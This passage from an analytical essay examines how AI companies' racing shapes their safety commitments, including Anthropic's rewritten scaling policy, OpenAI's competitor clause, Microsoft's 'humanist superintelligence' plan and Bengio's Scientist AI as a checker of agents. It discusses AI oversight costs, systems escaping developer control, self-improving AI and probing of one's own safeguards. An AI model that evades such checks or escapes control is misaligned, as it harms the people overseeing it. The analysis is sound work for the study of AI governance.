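Critics reply that each new careful company is one more competitor. Armstrong's model partly supports them. Adding a third team cuts the average gap between first and second place by a quarter, but adding a sixth cuts it by only a seventh, so earlier entrants do more damage. By that reasoning, OpenAI did more damage by challenging a dominant Google than Safe Superintelligence did by entering nine years later.

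The founders' motives can raise the chance of disaster in the model. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that AI companies race because their leaders fear one another, and such fear counts as enmity in the model. If A and B each come to regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, enmity in the earlier example doubles to 1 and A's safety level halves to 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, even though neither company has become more capable.

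On December 11, 2015, hours before OpenAI was publicly announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, from an initial offer of $175,000.

ChatGPT had a much larger effect. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build general AI first, but his company's product made Google move faster. Google had a conversational model called LaMDA by 2021 but had not released it widely, partly because it worried about errors and its reputation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", according to the *New York Times*. The newspaper reported in January 2023 that Google planned to approve products faster and "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, opened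 it to the public in March, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April.

Anthropic, by contrast, trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research because it did not want to speed up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. A company at the frontier can thus hold back for a while, but OpenAI started the rush anyway. A year later, Anthropic was advertising its largest Claude 3 model as better than its peers on most common benchmarks.

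On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and the signatories agreed and said that point had arrived.

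More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk signed it the same month he started xAI. He may have been sincere, since a company in a stag hunt can want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone, and the letter gave no company any assurance that the others would stop.

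Defenders of the careful companies answer that powerful AI was coming anyway. They argue that if cautious people had stayed out, less worried people would have built the most advanced models, and safety researchers would have had worse models to study. This argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. By 2021 Google and OpenAI were already competing, so one more laboratory changed less. In 2015 Google had few serious rivals, and its later reluctance to release LaMDA suggests that it might have moved more slowly without OpenAI, though nobody can say how long that reluctance would have lasted.

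The critics have the stronger evidence about speed up to 2024. ChatGPT changed Google's schedule and tolerance for risk within two months. The spread of the frameworks was almost as impressive, but there is no comparable case of a rival delaying a model because of Anthropic's good example.

### A fifth of the computing power

A company's own safety researchers also compete with its products for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over those four years.

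The pledge was large for its time, but it applied only to the chips OpenAI had already secured. If the company's stock of chips then tripled, the team's share would fall from a fifth to less than 7%.

OpenAI seems not to have delivered even that. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never given it anything close to 20%. Leike resigned the same month. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which was ten months old, and moved its remaining members to other groups.

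OpenAI never published how much the team used, so outsiders cannot calculate the shortfall. Han and colleagues found that pledges work when someone can detect and punish a breach. In this case, employees were best placed to detect a breach, but their only real way to punish one was to quit.

### A company with nothing to sell

Sutskever designed his next company so that products could not compete with safety. Safe Superintelligence planned to make its AI more capable "as fast as possible" while always keeping its safety work ahead. In remarks to Bloomberg quoted by GZERO Media, he said that the company's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that it would "not do anything else up until then". By "safe" he meant safe as a nuclear plant should be, rather than well moderated like a social network.

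Safe Superintelligence has no customers, so it isn't under pressure to release something every few months. But it also lacks the steady income that made caution easier in Han's game, and depends entirely on winning the final prize. Its investors can wait longer than customers would, but they expect a return. Globes reported in August 2026 that some were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress.

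Sutskever has become less sure of the plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the market's "rat race". But he said that superintelligence might take a long time, and that people would understand powerful AI only by seeing it at work. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and expected even the direct route to involve a gradual release.

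Sutskever also imagined the product as something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. That would make it an open-ended system rather than the finished mind that the founding statement might suggest. He said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he was not sure how. Altman and Brockman proposed their own limits a year later.

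Safe Superintelligence has also had to compete for computing power. Sutskever told Patel that the company's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because rivals spend so much on serving customers, sales staff and product features. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Nvidia's investment in July 2026 added another $5 billion, by FutureSearch's count. NVIDIA (2026) said it had invested after "rare access" to the company's research, and still described Safe Superintelligence as having one goal and one product. Sutskever said the research was now worth scaling up.

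By November 25, Safe Superintelligence had still not released the model rumoured for late August, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* After 29 months, the company had about 50 people and had raised roughly $8 billion, but it had published no model, product or paper. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts, put the chance of any release or announcement before the end of 2026 at 3%, down from 38% in August. It gave a 40% chance that the company would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

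## 2025 to 2026: human control as a company strategy, and what it costs

Safe Superintelligence tried to protect its safety work by not selling any products. Microsoft could not do the same because it already sold software to businesses around the world, so it set out to make human control part of the product. But until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI restricted what it could build.

### How Microsoft became free to pursue AGI

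Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 in return for the right to use and sell its models. Under the contract's AGI clause, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft could then keep the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. Axios describes a broader bar on pursuing AGI at all. The models Microsoft trained itself in those years were smaller language models and systems for images and voice.

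The new agreement, whose terms OpenAI (2025) published on October 28, 2025, allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI has declared AGI, its models must stay under a computing limit far above what the leading models of the time had needed. An independent panel must verify any declaration. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that come after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

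The October terms would still have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, so Microsoft stood to lose money if AGI arrived. The companies removed this AGI clause in April 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI will now pay until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive.

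The agreement added Microsoft to the race and gave it unusual protection if it falls behind. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October deal, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and it can sell OpenAI's models until 2032 even if its own are poor. In the earlier example of companies A and B, a company that was careful while its rival rushed scored 0. It would score more if it owned a large share of that rival. If its score rose to 2, being careful would be at least as good for it as rushing, whatever the rival did. Microsoft can therefore hold back more easily than Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence can, although part of its protection comes from profiting when OpenAI moves fast.

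### Suleyman's programme

Suleyman published his plan for a humanist superintelligence nine days after the agreement. The plan puts safety before speed, which Suleyman describes as "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating". He names three areas that particularly interest Microsoft AI: a personal AI companion, medicine and clean energy. He expects systems that each focus on one field to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than one system that can do everything.

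A medical diagnostic system, for example, produces one kind of answer, which researchers can check against cases they have already solved. A wrong answer may badly harm a patient, but it does not give the system any new powers. A general agent with access to email, code and money can fail in ways its makers never thought to test.

Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating no matter what would be a "crazy suicide mission" and that Microsoft would have to give up some capability to keep people in control. For example, he wants people to be able to control models in words they understand, but models do their internal work in vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read. A developer that insisted on words might get less from the same chips than one that let its models reason or communicate in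 vectors.

Axios also pointed out that Microsoft's approach could prove costlier or less efficient than approaches with fewer safeguards. Suleyman replied that this was "a difficult one to manage". He concedes in his essay that less safe systems may develop faster. If they do, competition will work against Microsoft's products unless customers prefer them or governments restrain the alternatives.

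The plan sets no threshold for how much autonomy is too much, and does not specify who at Microsoft could halt a product that exceeded it. The proposed companion would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which is hard to describe as a single field. On the same day, in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, Suleyman (2025) promised "the safest, most capable systems" that keep people in control, without mentioning that safety and capability might conflict.

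### Meta's personal superintelligence and Bengio's Scientist AI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had offered a different idea of human control in a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a future in which a few organisations direct superintelligence and automate all valuable work.

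In his letter, Zuckerberg focuses on who directs the AI and sets no limit on the subjects it covers or how independently it acts. He cites early signs of Meta's systems improving themselves as evidence that superintelligence is in sight. A person who can give a system instructions cannot necessarily stop it, and a billion users may want things that harm other users. Meta's plan is therefore closer to OpenAI's personal AGI than to Suleyman's bounded systems.

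Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to take away AI's ability to act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories to explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. The system has no goals of its own and only answers questions.

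Such a system could help researchers and check actions proposed by other AI systems. In an invented example, an agent proposes changing the settings of a power grid, and the Scientist AI has three theories of how the grid works.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

Theory A is the most likely, and if it is true, the change is harmless. A system that relied only on its most likely theory would therefore allow the change. Averaged over all three theories, however, the chance of serious harm is 5.6%, so a rule that blocks anything above 1% would stop the agent.

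A Scientist AI can be as general as any open-ended system, since it may answer questions about anything. It is safe because it cannot act, but someone else could undo that with a simple program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. The combination would be an agent. A company that used the Scientist AI as a check on an agent would also have to pay for two systems, and the checker would need to understand the agent's plans well enough to judge them. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It started with about $30 million, far less than the $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised.

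The three proposals limit different things:

| Proposal | Subject area | Freedom to act | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanist superintelligence | Particular fields | Restricted | Microsoft is pursuing it |
| Personal superintelligence | Whatever the user wants | No stated limit | Meta reports early signs of it |
| Scientist AI | Any question | Answers only | No goal of improving itself |

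### Why agents tend to beat tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise people will lose to systems that act, partly because waiting for a person causes delay. Relative to the AI's own working time, this delay grows as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI needs one minute to work out each step of a task, and a person needs nine minutes to check it. The task then takes ten times as long as it would without the person. If a new model needs only six seconds a step and the person checks as carefully as before, the supervised system still takes 9.1 minutes a step, which is 91 times as long as the unsupervised agent takes.

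Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, try something and learn from the result, whereas a pure tool has to learn from whatever other people have collected. An agent can also decide how long to think and which possibilities to explore.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, shows how much search can add. Its Elo rating was 3,055 when it played the move its neural network favoured, and 5,185 when it first searched through possible continuations. The version without search would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

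But AlphaGo Zero searched only among hypothetical moves on a board, so its makers could get this benefit without letting the program act in the outside world. A program can also learn by trial and error in a closed environment. Branwen's argument is therefore stronger against rules that make the AI wait for a person than against rules that confine it to one field. Suleyman proposes both kinds of limit, and the limits on autonomy are likely to hold Microsoft back more.

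### Why some buyers may still prefer a tool

Albergotti argues that Microsoft's business customers are not asking for superintelligence and would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". In work where mistakes are expensive, companies still need people to oversee the AI, and they spend heavily on customising it and building safeguards around it. A more controllable model would save them some of that money.

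Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in long tasks. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the task succeeds 82% of the time. A business might reasonably choose the more reliable system even if a rival's model could solve much harder problems.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a more ambitious case for specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many AI services, each with its own task, could together do almost everything people want from general AI, including developing new services, so nobody would need to build a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

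This reply is weaker if reliability itself comes from general capability, as it may. Albergotti notes that the unpredictability of today's models is tied to what makes them powerful. If the most reliable medical tool is the best general model with medical instructions, buyers who want a tool for one field will still pay the companies building general systems.

### Testing the reply in medicine

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a good test of this because Suleyman has presented it as an example of humanist superintelligence since the beginning. The system is an orchestrator, a program that coordinates several AI agents like a panel of doctors. The agents run on a general language model, which can come from another company.

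On October 22, 2026, Microsoft's researchers published a study of the system in *Science*. They tested it on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second group of everyday emergencies. The system started with only part of each case. It had to ask for information, order tests and revise its working diagnosis as the results came in, then give a final one. The researchers compared that answer with the expected diagnosis and estimated what the tests would have cost.

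MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, while general physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The result on complex cases is the basis for the main claim in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that the tool was more than twice as accurate as doctors. It also shows that the figure of about 20% for doctors in Suleyman's 2025 essay understated how accurate they are when they can look things up.

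Even so, the comparison favors the AI. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this difficult, but the study compared the system only with generalists working alone. The study also treated no patients, so it cannot show whether better answers in the simulation would lead to better health.

For the competition between general and bounded systems, the more revealing results are those for the underlying models. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives these approximate scores on the complex cases:

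| Underlying model | With a simple prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 69% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 79% | 83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 72% | 87% |

GPT-5 with a short prompt scored about ten points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with Microsoft's full medical system, MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit from a strong general model alone. Microsoft's researchers respond that gains naturally shrink as a model approaches the maximum score.

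The specialised layer, MAI-DxO, is still useful. With GPT-5, it cut the estimated medical bill by about $3,000 a case, from around $8,400. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on the complex cases until MAI-DxO improved it, so a newer general model is not automatically better in every field. Improving a model in medicine still takes specialised work, and a company that concentrates on medicine may do it best.

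But Microsoft's best results came from OpenAI's models. The researchers also tried models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and switching from a weak model to a strong one made more difference than adding MAI-DxO. Microsoft's leading example of a bounded system therefore depends on the progress of a company that wants to build general ones. MAI-DxO shows that a bounded product can be valuable, but a developer that gave up general models might not be able to make one.

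MAI-DxO also supports part of Branwen's argument. It chooses its own questions and tests, as an agent does, but it works in only one field and cannot treat patients. A bounded system can therefore keep some of the advantages of agency.

The study does not measure how many correct diagnoses would be lost by giving a doctor the final decision. Suppose the system is right in 83 of 100 hard cases and the doctor wrongly rejects a tenth of its right answers. About eight patients then lose a correct diagnosis, and the doctor must fix at least eight of the system's 17 mistakes to make up for it. Whether the doctor manages this might depend on skill, fatigue and overconfidence. The net effect matters for Amodei's view that people should often stay in charge even where their decisions are worse.

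Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, may provide some evidence. Patients will receive their normal care, and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This design protects patients while the system is unproven, but it will not show how doctors behave when they can see the AI's advice and overrule it.

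Microsoft has competitors in medical AI. Сизов reports that in October Google published a clinical study with the same hospital, in which its medical system AMIE talked to real patients while doctors supervised. OpenAI also says its AI can match or outperform doctors. A company that limits itself to medicine must therefore compete with developers that can spread the cost of a general model over many other uses.

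### Microsoft's own general models

Microsoft is trying to reduce its dependence on other companies' models. It is training a foundation model for health care with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and expects to release it in 2027. Mayo doctors will use it first in their own hospitals, where the partners can test and correct it. If the model beats the best general-purpose models at medical work, it will be much stronger evidence for Suleyman's plan than MAI-DxO, because Microsoft will control the underlying model as well as the limits around it.

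Microsoft's general-purpose models are behind the leaders. On the website that carries *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI advertises MAI-Thinking-1 as a model with "competitive reasoning" at a "mid-weight price". It also claims top results for the model on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the first three places in the general ranking that the testing firm Artificial Analysis published in November 2026 in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

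Microsoft's late start would explain that gap even if its safeguards had not slowed it down, so the gap does not show that putting human control first set the company back. Its superintelligence team had existed for only a year, and Suleyman had predicted that it would need a year or two to produce frontier models. The old contract had also held the company back.

### A safety tax that a developer measured

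The Chinese company Moonshot provides a much cleaner measurement. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to make misuse harder. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% as a result, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026).

The model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% it would otherwise have failed. But its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made. Moonshot also kept its place in the market. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models that anyone can download on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3.

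This loss of capability affects a narrow group of customers. A security team that wants AI to find flaws by attacking the team's own systems gets a weaker tool, while a hospital would probably notice no difference. The gain in safety is also limited. A model that scores 81% is still good at hacking, and because Moonshot has published the weights, other people can train the model further and may be able to restore what Moonshot removed.

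Moonshot's figure is good evidence that a developer can weaken one dangerous skill and stay competitive. It is little help in estimating how much less competitive a developer would become by making an agent wait for human approval, which affects every task the agent does.

### How much research still needs people

That disadvantage should be especially large in AI research, where a developer that needs fewer people might improve its models faster. Two reports from autumn 2026 seem to support this.

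METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

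Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration that October, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored unusually well, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment.

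The share of changes that involve a person reveals very little about how long the work takes, so we can't conclude from these figures that human involvement halved the speed Google DeepMind could have reached. Suppose a project consists of 100 equal changes, and AI does 12 of them instantly while people are involved in the other 88. If those 88 take as long as before, the project goes only 1.14 times as fast. If AI halves the time each of the 88 takes, the project goes about 2.3 times as fast.

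Google DeepMind's people may also be steering because the AI still makes mistakes, in which case removing them would slow the work. A rule would impose a safety tax only if it kept people involved after the AI no longer needed them. The two companies also measured different things: METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks, while the 88% figure concerns changes to code. Anthropic might well have a similar percentage.

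Google DeepMind's account soon changed. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The work may have sped up during those few weeks, or he may have used the term more broadly, to include AI that helps with research under close supervision. In that case, people were still guiding much of the work while AI made it faster, which would suggest that supervision is a smaller disadvantage than Branwen's argument implies.

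The reports show that AI can speed up research at a leading developer, which raises the possible benefit of taking people out of the process. To measure that benefit, a laboratory would have to run similar projects with and without compulsory human approval, then compare how long they took and what mistakes went uncaught.

### Has Microsoft kept to its programme?

Microsoft's medical work in 2026 mostly matches what Suleyman promised. It is limited to one field and meets an obvious need, and the Boston study will test the system alongside normal care before hospitals rely on it. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* links the health projects to "rigorous science" and partnerships. Suleyman wants to get the technology to patients as quickly as possible, but a hospital study is a sensible way to put avoiding harm first.

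Microsoft's other products look more like those of an ordinary AI company. Besides MAI-Thinking-1, it sells models for speech and images. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is an agentic model that helps engineers write software inside Microsoft's programming tools. Confining an AI to software contains it much less than confining it to medicine, because an AI that is good at software can also help build better AI.

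Microsoft is also giving AI more opportunities to act. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that Microsoft was bringing agents to Windows 11 in November 2026, while Suleyman was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. A year earlier he had defended Microsoft's own work on such AI. He can consistently believe that the technique is both dangerous and necessary, but the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic believe the same, so on this point his programme does little to distinguish Microsoft from them.

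Microsoft can put agents in Windows without breaking its promise of limited autonomy. An agent that can open a few files and must ask before sending anything has much less autonomy than one that can run a computer unattended. But the programme never defined the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft has crossed it. Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct is not meant to guide development until 2027.

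Microsoft's promise to give up capability to keep people in control is the hardest to check. A model delayed, weakened or withheld for that reason would be good evidence, especially if Microsoft published a figure for what it gave up. Moonshot, which has no comparable programme, has published such a figure for hacking, but Microsoft does not appear to have published one for any of its models.

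## 2025 to 2026: safety rules and safety spending that depend on rivals

The safety frameworks that large developers began publishing in 2023 set explicit thresholds, unlike Suleyman's programme. But several companies have since made some of the safeguards in their frameworks depend on what their rivals do.

### What companies will do if a rival is careless

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under its own conditions, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than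 the rival's.

If a rival released an unfiltered model that gives beginners real help with biological weapons, OpenAI could release a similar model with weaker filters than it would normally require, though it would still need some. OpenAI's leaders would make that decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and no outside body would check whether the four conditions were met.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI has kept the framework. It later published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. But OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including voluntary practices that go beyond the law, which are the ones a competitor clause can loosen.

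Other companies brought rivals into their frameworks in different ways. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. Meta's framework from that month sets a threshold based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, Meta's model can stay below that threshold without the framework needing a competitor clause. Microsoft also looked at how much help a model adds to what is already available, although it promised to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. In August 2025 SpaceXAI, then called xAI, published fixed limits for test scores, which do not change if a rival becomes less careful. For example, its models had to answer fewer than one in 20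 of the dangerous requests in its tests.

### When a rival's carelessness matters

These clauses make the most sense for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it. If four of five equally capable models refuse 99% of such requests and the fifth refuses none, lowering the refusal rate of one of the four to 90% would do little extra harm, since that person can already use the fifth. It might also spare legitimate researchers some mistaken refusals.

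The argument is much weaker for systems that escape their developers' control. Suppose five developers each run a system with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. A developer that makes its own system completely safe cuts that by 1.8 percentage points, to 7.8%. If one rival becomes careless and its risk rises to 10%, the developer still cuts the total by 1.7 points by making its own system safe. The rival's carelessness raises the total risk but barely changes how much the developer's own precautions reduce it.

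OpenAI's clause covers both kinds of danger, since its framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A rival's carelessness is a much better reason to relax safeguards against biological and chemical weapons than against AI that improves itself.

If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lead the rest to weaken their safeguards. Suppose five companies score 80 out of 100 for their safeguards and one drops to 40. The others could drop to 41 and still be more protective. If the careless company then drops to 30, they could drop to 31. OpenAI's third condition, that the adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, should prevent this. But a company could judge each small reduction harmless even if all the reductions together were not.

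A conditional promise can also support caution, as copying a rival's last move did in Han and colleagues' long races. OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless but does not require it to tighten them when rivals improve. Anthropic has promised to respond in both directions, but only after giving up a firmer promise.

### How Anthropic's pause became conditional

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The exception was wider by May 2025, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that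 its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

That exception was in a footnote, and the main text still contained a commitment to pause. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could install immediately, the company would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If that was not possible, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

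Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The reasoning in the footnote became the basis of the whole policy. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

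Anthropic cites a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the firm promise in anticipation. Semafor quotes an executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

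Anthropic replaced the old commitment with three promises about competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those the company concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
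| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise follows the rule that a company can spend only its lead on safety. The second resembles the stag hunt, but the necessary confidence is hard to reach with several rivals. If Anthropic thinks each of three rivals is 90% likely to be careful, and their choices are independent, there is a 73% chance that all three will be careful. With five rivals the chance is 59%, below the two-thirds that company A needed in the earlier example.

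Neither promise to delay applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is also when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

The revision did add some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other companies' systems already pose, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, must all approve the report. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement has no equivalent approval requirement.

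In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he credited it with admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking them later. The old promise was weaker than it sounded, since Anthropic could rewrite it and did. Even so, it gave employees and outsiders a clear way to tell whether the company had broken it. The new promises depend on Anthropic's assessment of its rivals, so a breach would be much harder to prove.

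### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its policy, the threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and the doubling plausibly owes much to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in the effective scale of training, a doubled year brings an 81-fold increase.

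The announcement followed eight days of statements that were consistent but could seem contradictory. In a revised share prospectus filed on November 2, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold but had not found that any current model had crossed it. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, and was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

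Three days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 9 Anthropic published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, judging that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed a second amendment to the prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had based its judgment that it met the threshold on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction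 of the company's research.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under its plan, the company will carry out ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It will also test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had already completed one part of the plan, a promise to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this for biological weapons filters on October 6, almost three months early.

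The promises to delay probably do not apply yet. The first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, but OpenAI and Google ranked just behind it that month, and OpenAI was also automating its research. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every such competitor has contained the risk. The announcement therefore affects Anthropic's security, records and reporting more than its speed.

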